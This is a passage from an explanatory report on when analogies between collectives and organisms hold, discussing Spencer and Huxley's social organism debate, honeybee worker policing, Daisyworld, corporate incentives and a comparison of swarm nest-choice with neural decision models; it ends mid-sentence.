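In *Leviathan*, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man, with the sovereign power as its soul, magistrates as its joints, and reward and punishment as its nerves. The sociologist Herbert Spencer objected in *The Social Organism* (1860) that magistrates are a kind of deputy sovereign, so it is odd to make them joints when the sovereign power is the soul. Hobbes was also inconsistent in matching memory with a group of people, the counsellors, but reason and will with equity and laws, which are abstractions.

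The second question helps because the first comparison that comes to mind often rests on appearances. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), who asked people to construct a persuasive analogy for a situation that matched the plot of a popular film they had seen. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with only 30% when it did not. Words like "queen" can cause the same problem. As Wheeler saw, an ant queen does not rule the colony, so someone who treats her as the equivalent of a chief executive has been misled by the name.

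The French engineer Sadi Carnot's 1824 comparison of a heat engine to a waterfall shows what systematicity adds. The power of a waterfall depends on the amount of water and the height of its fall. The power of a heat engine, he proposed, depends in the same way on the amount of heat and the difference in temperature between its hot and cold ends. Because these likenesses were connected, they led him to ask whether an engine's power is exactly proportional to the temperature difference, as a waterfall's is to its height. An isolated likeness would not have suggested that question. Carnot said that he did not know the answer and would examine the matter.

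The fourth question excludes links that sound relevant but don't show that the two things are alike. As Gentner and Jeziorski remark, the sun and planets are made of atoms, but this does not make the solar system any more like an atom. Similarly, a company's employees are organisms, but this does not make the company any more like an organism.

Mixed analogies are hard to spot when each comparison seems sensible on its own. For instance, a speaker might attribute goals to a company by comparing it to a person, and an ability to repair itself by comparing it to an ant colony. The mixing is much easier to see in an example that Gentner and Jeziorski take from the *New Yorker*, in which a college sits on a launching pad and flexes its muscles.

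The last question matters more for collectives than for most other targets, because the members of a collective cause what it does. A founder's ambition may lead her company to open new shops, but this influence does not make the company similar to her or show that it has an ambition of its own. To show that, we would need to find the same relations in both, such as an aim that persists through setbacks and shapes a range of actions.

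A comparison can pass all six questions and still lead to a false conclusion. The questions test only whether an analogy is well constructed, so its conclusions still have to be checked against the facts. Carnot's analogy passed all six, but he thought heat was a substance that is never created or destroyed. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can be converted into work.

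Gentner and Jeziorski use the word "metaphor" more broadly than this report does. For them it covers many kinds of comparison, including matches of appearance such as "her arms were pale swans", and an analogy is the special case in which only relations match. In this report a metaphor has no fixed mapping, so nothing can be both an analogy and a metaphor. A market metaphor that is "systematic" in their sense therefore counts as an analogy here if the speaker has committed herself to the mapping.

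### Norton's objection to formal rules

The philosopher John Norton thinks the search for rules of this kind is hopeless. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he starts with the simplest rule, which is that if two things share a property M and one of them also has P, the other has P too. This rule permits far too much. Dark areas on the moon look like seas but contain no water. Sound waves need air and water waves need water, so nineteenth-century physicists wrongly concluded that light waves also need a medium. Requiring a causal relation would not have helped them, since air does carry sound.

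Adding conditions to the rule creates new problems. A rule that mentions causes needs another rule for recognising causes, and philosophers have never agreed on one. Norton argues that however elaborate the rules become, people eventually have to rely on judgement.

He proposes that a particular fact about both systems, which he calls the fact of analogy, justifies an analogical inference. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and watched them grow until they joined it. He compared them to mountain peaks on Earth that catch the sun before the plains do. But the inference depended on the fact that the patterns on the moon were shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight, so Galileo could just as well have mentioned a person whose nose lights up first as she turns her face towards a lantern.

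On this view, if we doubt an analogy we should investigate the fact behind it and stop weighing likenesses against differences. Engineers do this with the Reynolds analogy, which says that a fluid flowing through a tube loses momentum and heat to the walls by the same mechanism. In one form it states that

f/8 = St,

where f measures the loss of momentum through friction and St measures the transfer of heat. They test it by measuring both sides. The equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow, but fails for liquids in turbulent flow and for any fluid that flows smoothly. Pequeno and Glazier treated the likeness between ant colonies and single animals in much the same way when they measured how colonies' energy use rises with mass.

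In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) replies that Norton is right about universal rules but asks too much of criteria. We shouldn't expect criteria to work like the rules of deductive logic, but they can still help us decide which conjectures are worth exploring, and they give critics specific questions to ask anyone who proposes an analogy. Bartha also argues that Norton's account covers only some analogies, because the common fact is often what the analogy is supposed to help us discover.

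Bartha's second point applies to many claims about collectives. When someone first compares a swarm with a brain, nobody knows whether the two share a mechanism, so there is no established fact of analogy to consult. At this stage, researchers can use the five steps to reject the comparison or to decide what to investigate, but Norton is right that only research on the swarm itself can establish the conclusion.

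### Spencer's social organism and Huxley's reply

Spencer's essay suits the full procedure because he listed both likenesses and differences. He wanted to show that societies grow and are not manufactured by lawmakers. He observed that nobody had ordered Lancashire to make cotton or Staffordshire to make pottery, yet the division of labour had become steadily more complete while each citizen pursued his own welfare. The two lists can be combined in one table.

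| | Living body | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | grows from a small beginning | does the same |
| Likeness | becomes more complex as it grows | does the same |
| Likeness | its parts come to depend on one another | does the same |
| Likeness | outlives the units that compose it | does the same |
| Difference | has a definite outer form | has none |
| Difference | forms a continuous mass | has scattered members |
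| Difference | its units mostly stay in place | its members move about |
| Difference | only a special tissue feels | every member feels |

Spencer thought the differences were smaller than they looked. Many plants and simple animals have no definite form either, and some consist of cells scattered through jelly. Citizens can move about, but farmers and manufacturers work in the same place for years, and others take over when they leave. Even the last difference did not hold for all animals, because the lowest have no nervous system and all their parts share whatever sensitivity there is.

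Spencer then worked through the parallels in detail. He compared the circulation of commodities to that of blood, and telegraph wires running beside railways to nerves running beside arteries. He likened Parliament to the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, because it averages the interests of the different classes as the brain averages the interests of life. He even thought it significant that people call both Parliament and a kind of consciousness "representative". This is an extraneous association, since we learn nothing from the shared word about how either one works.

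Spencer drew his political conclusion from the last difference. He argued that the parts of an animal should serve the whole because the whole can be happy or miserable. In a society, only the members are conscious, so he concluded that the state exists only for their good and that it is wrong to sacrifice citizens for its supposed benefit.

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley answered Herbert Spencer in *Administrative Nihilism* (1871), which defended state education against people who thought the state should do little more than police its citizens. Huxley regarded Spencer as the most consistent of them. He quoted Spencer's likenesses between a society and a body, including the comparison of Parliament with the brain, and said they seemed very just. But he argued that a body would not last long if each muscle insisted that the nervous system had no right to interfere with it, except to stop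 it from hindering another muscle, and each gland claimed a similar right to secrete as it pleased. Huxley concluded that the analogy, if it counted for anything, favoured far more government than existed at the time, and more than he himself wanted.

He therefore declined to use the argument. He wrote that societies depend on an express or implied contract, in which members who could exist independently give up some freedom for the benefits of association. No higher organism forms this way. He preferred to compare a society to a molecule, whose atoms keep their own powers and can break it up by leaving.

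Spencer's essay already goes wrong at the first step of the procedure, because its source keeps changing. When he wants to play down the difference in feeling, he uses an animal with no nervous system, but when he discusses Parliament he uses a vertebrate with a cerebrum, and no animal is both. He said he was comparing societies with living bodies in general and denied any specific comparison with the human body. But this leaves him free to choose whichever creature suits the point, which the rule against mixed analogies is meant to prevent.

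The same comparison could support opposite politics because Spencer and Huxley drew different conclusions from it at the second step. A changing source does not explain this difference. Spencer concluded that the state exists for its citizens. Huxley concluded, for the sake of argument, that the government should direct citizens as the brain directs muscles. Neither conclusion follows from the fact that bodies and societies both grow, become complex and outlive their parts.

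The fourth step is to ask why it is good for a brain to control the muscles. Spencer's answer is that the animal as a whole can feel and a muscle cannot. In a society the members feel and the whole does not, so this reason for control is missing from the second column. That is an essential difference for Huxley's conclusion, regardless of the other seven rows.

The fifth step shows that Spencer's conclusion depends entirely on the last row, which is a difference, so his four likenesses and many pages of parallels add nothing to it. Huxley's conclusion depends on a likeness, and the difference in the last row undermines it. The two men could agree on nearly every row because most of the rows were irrelevant to their disagreement.

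Huxley's argument can also be read as a practical one: parts that depend on one another need central direction, or the whole will fail. The vertical relation is then the link between dependence and direction, which is not reliable in either column. Spencer had noted that the organs of a body compete for blood and get more of it when they do more work, and that trades had come to depend on one another without anybody directing them. Even if muscles may need a brain to coordinate them, it does not follow that cotton mills need a government ministry to direct them.

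Spencer's conclusion doesn't settle how much the state should do, because a state that exists for its citizens may have to do a great deal for them. Huxley's real case for government action concerned the neighbour who lets his drains poison the air, exposing everyone nearby to typhoid and diphtheria. He added that the more civilised a society is, the more each person's actions affect all the others. This is close to Spencer's third likeness, the mutual dependence of parts, but Huxley uses it as a fact about towns and doesn't need to compare society to a body. Deciding whether the state should regulate drains would require finding out how much disease they cause and how much of it inspectors could prevent.

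## Finding the boundary of the whole and checking whose goals it serves

Spencer admitted that a society, unlike a body, has no definite outer form, but he thought the difference was small. It matters more to anyone who wants to attribute goals to a collective, because we can't tell whether the parts serve the whole until we know which parts belong to it. If we count the beekeeper as part of the hive, for example, selling honey is something the hive does.

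### Three tests for a boundary

There are at least three ways to decide where one living thing ends. A unit of selection reproduces as a whole, so natural selection favours or eliminates it as a whole. A self-maintaining organisation is a set of processes that keep one another going, as the gut feeds the heart and the heart supplies the gut with blood. A unit that acts gathers information about its surroundings and uses it to pursue its own goals. All three descriptions fit a dog, so we rarely have to choose between them, but we do have to choose for honeybees. This is partly because biologists and philosophers understand self-maintenance in two different ways.

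| Test | Honeybee colony | Single worker bee |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of selection | passes approximately | fails, since workers rarely reproduce |
| Self-maintenance as metabolism | fails | passes |
| Self-maintenance as regulation of the parts | passes to some degree | passes |
| Unit that acts | passes | disputed |

Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, finds the selection test easy to apply. The queen and drones pass on genes and the workers only help them, so the hive is the unit that forms lineages. Twyman and Gardner set a stricter standard, with a proof that assumes a single queen and sterile workers. If workers can breed, or a colony has several queens, selection also acts inside the colony, and all six links between selection and optimisation fail. The colony's total success then no longer shows whose genes are gaining. Colonies in which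 one queen has all the reproductive potential are rare, and biologists have described them only in some stingless bees and ants. Honeybee workers can lay eggs that develop into males, so a honeybee colony meets this standard only approximately.

Canciani and colleagues apply the test of self-maintenance by asking what regulates the bees. A worker nurses the brood from about her second day to her eleventh, does other jobs in the nest until about her eighteenth, and then forages. A hormone in each bee drives this schedule. Foragers slow it down by passing on a chemical with their nectar, so fewer young bees join them when there are already plenty. This is ordinary self-organisation among workers. But the queen and the larvae, which are not on the schedule, also release chemicals that speed it up or slow it down. After a colony swarms to a new nest, no new workers emerge for at least three weeks,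 and some old foragers become nurses again and regrow the glands that make food for larvae. Canciani and colleagues suggest that the chemicals from the queen and the brood cause this change, and conclude that the colony as a whole controls its members.

A supporter of self-organisation could reply that the queen and larvae are also parts of the colony, so their chemicals are just more local interactions. The comparison with the common wasp is better evidence. When a wasp queen dies, her workers almost stop foraging, lay eggs in cells that already contain eggs, and turn to cannibalism. When honeybees lose their queen, they keep foraging, enlarge the cells of a few young larvae, and feed these larvae royal jelly to turn them into queens. A honeybee colony can therefore stay organised after losing its most important member, and can even replace her.

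Mann uses metabolism instead. She defines an organism as a collection of parts unified by one centred network of chemical reactions, which turns food into energy for the whole. The bee has such a network and the hive doesn't, so the bee is the organism. Some philosophers hold that nothing can fully be an organism while it is part of a larger one. Mann argues that, on this view, calling the hive an organism would make a honeybee less of one than the solitary blue-banded bee, although the two have much the same anatomy and physiology.

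To identify what acts, Mann looks for the level at which the parts' sensing and responding serve the survival of one thing. For a solitary bee this is the bee itself, but in a honeybee colony it is mostly the hive. Honeypot ants are an even clearer case, because up to half of a colony's workers hang from the nest roof with their abdomens full of food for the others, much as fat cells store energy in a mammal. Each ant still has its own metabolism, so Mann counts it as an organism but not as the main agent. She admits drones are harder to classify, because it isn't clear whether a drone puts the hive's survival before his own.

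None of these tests depends on how much a colony resembles an animal. In *Social Insects and the Individuality Thesis* (2009), the philosopher Andrew Hamilton and his colleagues Nathan Smith and Matthew Haber objected to defining superorganisms by such resemblance, because similarity alone doesn't show which likenesses matter. They proposed asking instead whether a colony is cohesive enough for selection to act on it as an individual. Asking about a specific property is good advice even for someone who prefers another test, because a listener can check a claim like "the hive can replace its queen" without having to guess what "superorganism" means.

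### Does an agent have to produce itself?

Enactivism, an approach to the mind that starts from how living bodies maintain themselves, makes self-maintenance a condition of agency. A bacterium's chemical reactions produce a membrane that holds those reactions together, so the bacterium has a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, contrast this with a robot, whose designers decide both where it ends and what counts as success.

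The theory takes three conditions for agency from earlier work. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, must change its relation to them more than they do, and must act on needs that arise from keeping itself in existence. These conditions don't strictly require living tissue. Other processes that depend on one another to continue might be enough, so the theory doesn't rule out collective agents.

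A flock of starlings fails the condition about needs. Computer simulations reproduce flocking with three rules: each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and stays near the centre. The flock may form a real pattern and move itself, but it exists when the birds follow the rules and ceases to exist when they don't, with no intermediate condition in which it could detect trouble and adjust. An ant or bee colony comes closer to meeting this condition. The insects' behaviour affects the colony's food stores and temperature, which in turn affect the insects' behaviour in ways that keep the colony alive. Guards turn away strangers, and defenders die to protect the nest.

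Stapleton and Froese still think that a colony is less unified than a body, since it moves to a new nest only because each ant walks there. But this looser unity makes colonies their clearest example of a collective agent, an agent made of agents. The cells of a body may be too tightly controlled to count as agents. Mann agrees that the colony is an agent, but she thinks the bee stops being a separate agent within it, whereas Stapleton and Froese's account requires the bee to keep some agency.

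López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, give a stricter version of the enactivist condition. Stable behaviour is not enough, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats show it as well as cells. An agent must rebuild the structures that keep it going and change how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. A collective qualifies only if the group itself does the rebuilding and has its own standard of viability.

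These conditions are much stronger than the definition of an agent used so far, which a thermostat barely meets. They help us decide whether a goal is the system's own, because applying them means asking what happens to the system when it stops pursuing that goal. We don't need them to predict that the system will pursue it. A colony dies if it stops foraging, whereas a thermostat that fails to heat the room remains intact and only the people in the room suffer.

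### Clements's plant community

The American ecologist Frederic Clements gave a collective the wrong boundary. In *Plant Succession* (1916) he argued that a plant community is an organism that arises, grows, matures, reproduces and dies. When farmers abandon a field, weeds grow first, then grasses and shrubs, and eventually trees. Clements thought that each stage prepares the ground for the next, until the community reaches its climax, a mature state fixed by the climate. After a fire the stages repeat, and he regarded this as the community reproducing.

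Henry Gleason replied in *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association* (1926) that a community is only the set of plants whose seeds happened to arrive at a place where they could grow. He pointed out that the forest beside the Mississippi changes so gradually along the river that neighbouring stretches look alike while distant ones differ greatly. This makes it hard to say where one such organism would stop and the next begin.

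The British ecologist Arthur Tansley was more sympathetic. He accepted that mature vegetation is unified enough to be called a "quasi-organism", but in *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts and Terms* (1935) he refused to drop the "quasi". He proposed the word "ecosystem" for the plants and animals together with the soil, climate and other physical conditions. He wrote that ecologists mentally isolate such systems to study them, although the systems overlap and interact. An ecosystem's boundary can therefore be useful even if the system doesn't maintain it.

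Clements's view that plant communities are organisms predicts that the species in a community should appear and disappear together as we climb a mountain, while Gleason's view predicts that each species should have its own range. Robert Whittaker tested this in the Great Smoky Mountains by counting trees at different elevations and on wetter and drier slopes. In results published in 1956, he found that each species became more common and then rarer in its own way, and peaked in a different place from the others. John Curtis and his students found similar gradual changes in the forests of Wisconsin. Fossil pollen later showed that North American trees had spread north at different speeds and by different routes after the last ice age, and that some combinations of species that were common then no longer exist anywhere.

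Plants do affect one another. For example, a shrub may shelter seedlings that would otherwise die. Communities can also have sharp edges where the soil changes abruptly. But a species that can leave one community and thrive in another isn't much like an organ. Clements also had no good counterpart for reproduction, because a burnt forest regrows from seeds from many places and has no single parent forest whose traits it could inherit. His comparison was still a proper analogy, because other people could show that it was wrong.

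### Unity of purpose

A collective with a clear boundary may still have no goals of its own, because its parts may pursue competing ones. Samir Okasha uses "unity of purpose" to mean that the parts' activities all serve one common goal. According to a review of his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he regards this unity as a precondition for treating an evolved thing as an agent. We can explain what a person does by her beliefs and wants only if they are coherent enough to belong to one mind. Similarly, we can explain a bird's wings, song and nest-building by the bird's goal of leaving descendants only if they all contribute to that goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) connects this condition with the question of whether such goals are facts, products of human bias or a useful research tool.

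Organisms usually meet the condition, but not always. Some male house mice carry a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype, which damages the sperm that lack it and so gets into about 90% of their offspring instead of the usual half. The function of this damage is to spread the t haplotype, even though the mouse's own fertility may suffer.

Groups meet the condition much less often. Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect societies as divided organisms*, say that groups are usually complex because their members work at cross-purposes, and that social insects are the most obvious exception. We can't establish unity of purpose by watching bees cooperate, since cooperation may suit each bee. We have to find a case where a member could benefit at the colony's expense, and see what happens. Biologists have studied one such case in detail.

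### The arithmetic of worker policing

In most ants, bees and wasps, workers can't mate but can still lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* describes how the queen and the workers can therefore compete to produce the colony's sons. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks note that workers who lay eggs may forage less, which makes the colony less productive. The queen or other workers counter this by policing, in which they attack the worker who lays or destroy her eggs.

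To work out who benefits from policing, we need to know how closely a worker is related to each kind of male. Relatedness here is the chance that a gene picked at random from the worker is also present in the male because both inherited it from the same ancestor.

Half of a worker's genes came from the queen, and a son of the queen has a one-half chance of carrying any given one of those. The worker's relatedness to him is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25.

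The calculation for another worker's son has two parts. If the gene came from the queen, the other worker has it with a chance of one half and passes it to her son with a chance of one half. This contributes 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. If the gene came from the worker's father, the other worker is sure to have it provided that they share a father, because a male has only one set of genes and gives all of it to every daughter. She again passes it on with a chance of one half. If the queen has mated with n males who fathered equal shares of a large colony, two workers share a father with a chance of 1/n, so this part contributes 1/2 × 1/n × 1/2 = 1/(4n). The average relatedness to other workers' sons is therefore

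1/8 + 1/(4n).

| Males the queen mated with | Relatedness to the queen's sons | Average relatedness to other workers' sons | Prediction from relatedness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | workers leave each other's eggs alone |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | workers are indifferent |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | workers destroy each other's eggs |

A worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5, however many males the queen has mated with. So each worker would gain most by laying eggs herself, and when the queen has had many mates, each would also gain by stopping other workers from laying.

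Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, so workers should police one another's egg-laying. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher found that they do, removing other workers' eggs far more quickly than queens' eggs. Only about one in a thousand males in a colony with a queen is a worker's son. Twyman and Gardner's assumption that workers are sterile is therefore nearly true of honeybees in practice, although the workers are physically able to breed.

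Evidence from one species can't show that relatedness is the reason, and comparisons between species gave conflicting results at first. According to *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006), researchers in Lausanne compared 50 species in 2004 and found no link between multiple mating and policing. Two years later, Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared 90 species and found that colonies rear about a hundred times fewer workers' sons where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. According to lecture slides from the University of Sussex, there would be a one in ten billion chance of seeing so strong a pattern if relatedness made no difference.

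This is strong evidence that relatedness matters, but policing can also have other causes. For example, if laying workers leave the colony with much less food, selection may favour stopping them even when the queen has mated once. Foster and Ratnieks (2001) add that conflict over how many males and females to rear can favour suppressing workers' sons. So policing in a species whose queens mate once does not refute the arithmetic, which predicts a difference between species, other things being equal.

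Evidence from within a single species would be more persuasive, because the colonies would have more in common. In 2001 Ratnieks et al. reported that Saxon wasps police when their queen has mated several times but not when she has mated once. Later research disputed this and attributed the pattern to how far the colonies had developed through the season.

The figures also don't predict whether a worker will lay. In Wenseleers's (2004) model, this depends on both relatedness and policing, which makes laying less worthwhile because the eggs are likely to die. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* supports a different route to sterile workers, in which a worker gives up her own sons because she is closely related to the siblings she helps to rear. Colonies can therefore get unity of purpose from either shared interests or enforcement, and honeybees rely heavily on enforcement.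 If a honeybee colony loses its queen and cannot replace her, policing breaks down, many workers start to lay, and the colony raises a last batch of males before it dies out.

Even in a colony without laying workers, the members' interests may conflict. When the queen has mated once, workers are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers, so they gain from rearing more females than suits the queen. Twyman and Gardner note that this kind of conflict can make a colony worse adapted, including in traits over which there is no conflict. Unity of purpose is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who says a colony has it should specify for which activities.

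### Gaia and Daisyworld

In the 1970s, the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that living things keep the Earth's temperature and atmosphere suitable for life. They called this self-regulating system Gaia. The biologists Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins objected that natural selection could not have produced it, since the Earth has no offspring and has not competed with other planets. They also doubted that organisms would use their own resources to improve the atmosphere when others could benefit without contributing.

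Andrew Watson and Lovelock (1983) replied in *Biological Homeostasis of the Global Environment* with a model called Daisyworld. Only black and white daisies grow on this imaginary planet, and its sun slowly gets brighter. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 degrees. Black daisies absorb more sunlight and are therefore warmer than white ones. If T is the planet's average temperature and A is the share of sunlight it reflects, the local temperatures are

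T_black = T + 20(A − 0.25)

T_white = T + 20(A − 0.75).

Black daisies are thus always 10 degrees warmer than white ones. For both kinds to survive side by side, they must grow equally fast, so their temperatures have to be equally far from 22.5 degrees. That puts the black daisies at 27.5 and the white ones at 17.5. Substituting either value gives

T = 32.5 − 20A.

As the sun gets brighter, white daisies spread and A rises, so the planet becomes slightly cooler. With the model's usual settings, both kinds of daisy can grow while the sun's output increases by more than 80%. Over that range the average temperature falls from about 26 to 19 degrees, whereas on a bare planet it would rise from about 5 to 51.

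Daisyworld answers part of the objection by showing that a planet can regulate its temperature without competing with other planets and without any daisy making a sacrifice. But nothing in the model has the goal of regulating the planet. Each patch of daisies grows or shrinks according to its own temperature. The planet's temperature stays steady only because black daisies warm both themselves and the planet, while white daisies cool both.

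In 1998 David Robertson and Joseph Robinson changed the model so that the daisies could evolve to suit whatever temperature they experienced. The daisies then no longer needed the planet to stay near 22.5 degrees, and the regulation broke down. Timothy Lenton and Lovelock replied in 2000 that the regulation returns if daisies can adapt only so far, which is plausible for real plants. Either way, the regulation depends on what suits the daisies. Honeybees, unlike daisies, have a way of stopping members who would benefit at the colony's expense.

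Life has also sometimes made the real Earth less habitable. When bacteria began to release large amounts of oxygen more than two billion years ago, the gas was poisonous to many other microbes and may have helped cause a severe ice age. Whether the Earth regulates itself is a question about feedback, which scientists can investigate by measuring temperatures and gases. To claim that the Earth wants to stay habitable, they would also need evidence that its parts serve that goal when it conflicts with their own.

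### Where a company ends, and what holds it together

A company's boundary depends on the question. We can use company law to find out who can be sued. To find out who does the work, we may have to include agency cleaners, freelance programmers and a supplier that makes parts for nobody else. Employees also belong to families, unions and professional bodies, and may own shares in a competitor through a pension fund. They can resign, whereas a worker bee belongs to one colony and cannot live long without it.

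Organisations do maintain themselves in some of the ways organisms do. A company earns money and uses it to recruit and train people, who then earn more money for it. The job of finance director continues when the finance director leaves. Stapleton and Froese note that institutions are independent of the people who pass through them and can even face their own members in court. They think that institutions may fit the enactivist conditions, but that a society is not fully an organism. They are glad that it isn't, because an institution that controlled us as a colony controls its ants would leave us little freedom.

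| In a honeybee colony | In a company | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The colony replaces lost members and carries on | It hires successors and carries on | fairly close |
| Guards recognise members by smell | Contracts and company law say who belongs | loose |
| Workers share genes with the colony's offspring | Pay ties employees' income to the company's results | loose |
| Workers destroy each other's eggs | Managers, auditors and colleagues check the work | loose |
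| A worker cannot live for long alone | Employees can leave | fails |

The philosopher Christian List thinks that companies really are agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports his view that social scientists represent firms, courts and states as pursuing goals and could not otherwise make sense of what they do. But we still have to ask whether the members of any particular company serve one goal. Because they have no shared genes to make them do so, companies use contracts, pay and monitoring instead.

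An employment contract gives the employer the right to direct the employee's work, within limits, in return for a wage. This is useful because nobody can list in advance every task that will come up. But it also leaves room for an employee to do the minimum, or to choose suppliers she likes over cheaper ones.

Pay can give employees a stake in the result, and here the comparison with relatedness is fairly exact. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping a relative tends to spread if rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Suppose a firm has 100 partners who share its profit equally. A partner who cares only about money will make an extra effort if 0.01b > c, where b is what the effort earns the firm and c is its cost to her. Her share of 0.01 plays the role of r and is much smaller than the relatedness of 0.25 between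 a worker bee and the queen's sons. Profit-sharing will therefore do little in a large firm unless the partners also care about their colleagues or the work.

Managers have the same problem. Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) pointed out in *Theory of the Firm* that an owner who runs her own company pays for her own luxuries, but once she has sold most of the shares, the other shareholders pay for most of what she spends on luxuries. If she keeps a tenth of the company, she pays only a tenth of the price of a private jet.

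Monitoring is the counterpart of worker policing. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, considered teams whose members' contributions are hard to separate, such as two people lifting a heavy load into a truck. Each is tempted to slack, so the team may benefit from having somebody watch them. The watcher may slack too, so Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the watcher keep whatever profit is left after the others have been paid. A honeybee colony doesn't need this arrangement, because each bee that destroys an egg already gains from doing so.

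Monitoring and pay also work only on what a company measures. In 2016, US regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo because staff with demanding sales targets had opened as many as two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over several years. Its incentives had united the staff behind the goal of opening accounts, which is different from serving customers and turned out to be bad for the bank.

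Lack of relatedness doesn't rule out unity of purpose in a company. In an earlier model that Twyman and Gardner discuss, a group of unrelated members can come close to counting as one agent if every member can expect the same success and so has nothing to gain by competing. Few companies come near this condition, since colleagues compete for promotion. But people can adopt an organisation's aims as their own, which has no obvious counterpart in bees, and may go on serving those aims when nobody is checking.

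To find out whether a company has a goal of its own, we should look for decisions in which that goal conflicts with the interests of the people who decide. If managers receive a bonus for each new shop, growth in the number of shops is mainly evidence of how they respond to the bonus. We learn more about the company's goal if managers propose closing their own division because the money would earn more elsewhere, and if their successors do the same.

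## Comparing how brains and insect colonies choose

A collective whose members all serve one goal still has to choose how to reach it. A honeybee swarm makes such a choice when it needs a new home, and researchers have compared this in detail with how a brain decides between options. This is probably the strongest candidate for a close match between a collective and a single animal, because equations describe both processes.

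### How a swarm picks a nest

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave the hive with their mother queen and cluster nearby for a few days. Several hundred of the oldest bees act as scouts and look for a cavity to live in. Seeley, Visscher and Passino, in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, describe how the zoologist Martin Lindauer first noticed this behaviour when he saw bees performing waggle dances on the surface of a swarm. Foragers in a hive use this dance to direct other bees to food, but these dancers carried no nectar or pollen and were advertising nest sites instead.

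The choice involves five kinds of event.

1. Discovery: a scout finds a cavity and judges how good it is.
2. Dancing: she returns to the swarm and dances, more energetically for a better site, and some of the bees that follow her dance go to see the site for themselves.
3. Abandonment: scouts lose interest in a site after a while, sooner if it is poor.
4. Stop signals: a scout from one site butts her head against a bee dancing for another site and gives a short buzz. A dancer who receives several of these usually stops.
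5. Quorum: once enough scouts support one site, they begin to make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight, and the swarm leaves for that site.

A bee colony can choose a good site without any bee comparing the sites, because a good site gains supporters faster and keeps them longer. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* notes that individual bees and ants do not seem to pick the best of several homes by comparing them, and suggests that many comparisons may be too demanding for them.

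### The commitment equation

Biologists model this process by tracking the share of scouts that supports each site. Let x_A and x_B be the shares committed to sites A and B, and x_U the share still uncommitted, so that the three add up to 1. For two sites, the equation used by Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, is

dx_A/dt = γ_A x_U + ρ_A x_U x_A − α_A x_A − β_B x_A x_B,

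and site B has a matching equation. The left-hand side is the speed at which support for A grows. The first term on the right is discovery, in which uncommitted scouts find A by themselves at rate γ_A. The second is recruitment. This requires an uncommitted scout to meet a dancer, so it depends on both shares multiplied together. The third is abandonment, at rate α_A. In the last term, scouts from B meet dancers for A and give them stop signals, which make them uncommitted again. Each additional site adds another term of this last kind.

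The four rates depend on the quality v of the site:

γ = kv, ρ = hv, α = k/v, β = hv.

Here k sets how active the scouts are on their own, and h sets how strongly they influence one another. The rate β_B depends on the quality of B because B's scouts send the signals.

Suppose that A has a quality of 2 and B a quality of 1, that k and h are both 1, and that 30% of the scouts support A, 20% support B and 50% are uncommitted.

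| Term | Change in support for A | Change in support for B |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| Recruitment | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Abandonment | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Stop signals | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Total per unit of time | +1.09 | +0.28 |

At this point support for A is growing almost four times as fast as support for B, although A is only twice as good. Growth slows as the uncommitted scouts run out. After that, one site can gain much support only if the other loses it.

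### The same choice in a model of the brain

Neuroscientists describe simple choices in similar terms. In a model that Marius Usher and James McClelland published in 2001, a separate population of neurons accumulates evidence for each option. If y_A is the activity of the population for option A, it changes in each short interval dt by

dy_A = (I_A − λy_A − wy_B) dt + noise.

I_A is the evidence arriving for A, λ is the rate at which activity leaks away, and w is how strongly the population for B inhibits the population for A. The choice occurs when one population's activity reaches a threshold.

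| In the swarm | In the neural model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scouts committed to a site | Activity of the neurons for an option | close |
| Scouts find the site and judge it | Evidence for the option arrives | loose |
| Scouts abandon the site | Activity leaks away | close |
| Scouts give stop signals to dancers for other sites | Each population inhibits the other | fairly close |
| Dancers recruit uncommitted scouts | No counterpart in this simple model | fails |
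| A quorum of scouts settles the choice | Activity reaches a threshold | close |

The second row is a loose match because scouts have to go out and look for sites. UKRI's *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insects*, a description of a research project, points out that some neural models, by contrast, assume information about every option arrives at the same steady rate. It adds that this contrast is partly false, since brains also have to gather information actively in some tasks, such as when we move our eyes to see something better. The fourth row is only a fairly close match because a stop signal requires two bees to meet. The loss from stop signals therefore depends on x_A times x_B, whereas inhibition in the neural model depends on y_B alone.

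These differences mean that the two equations are not the same, but both can sometimes be reduced to a simpler one. Subtracting the neural equation for B from the one for A gives

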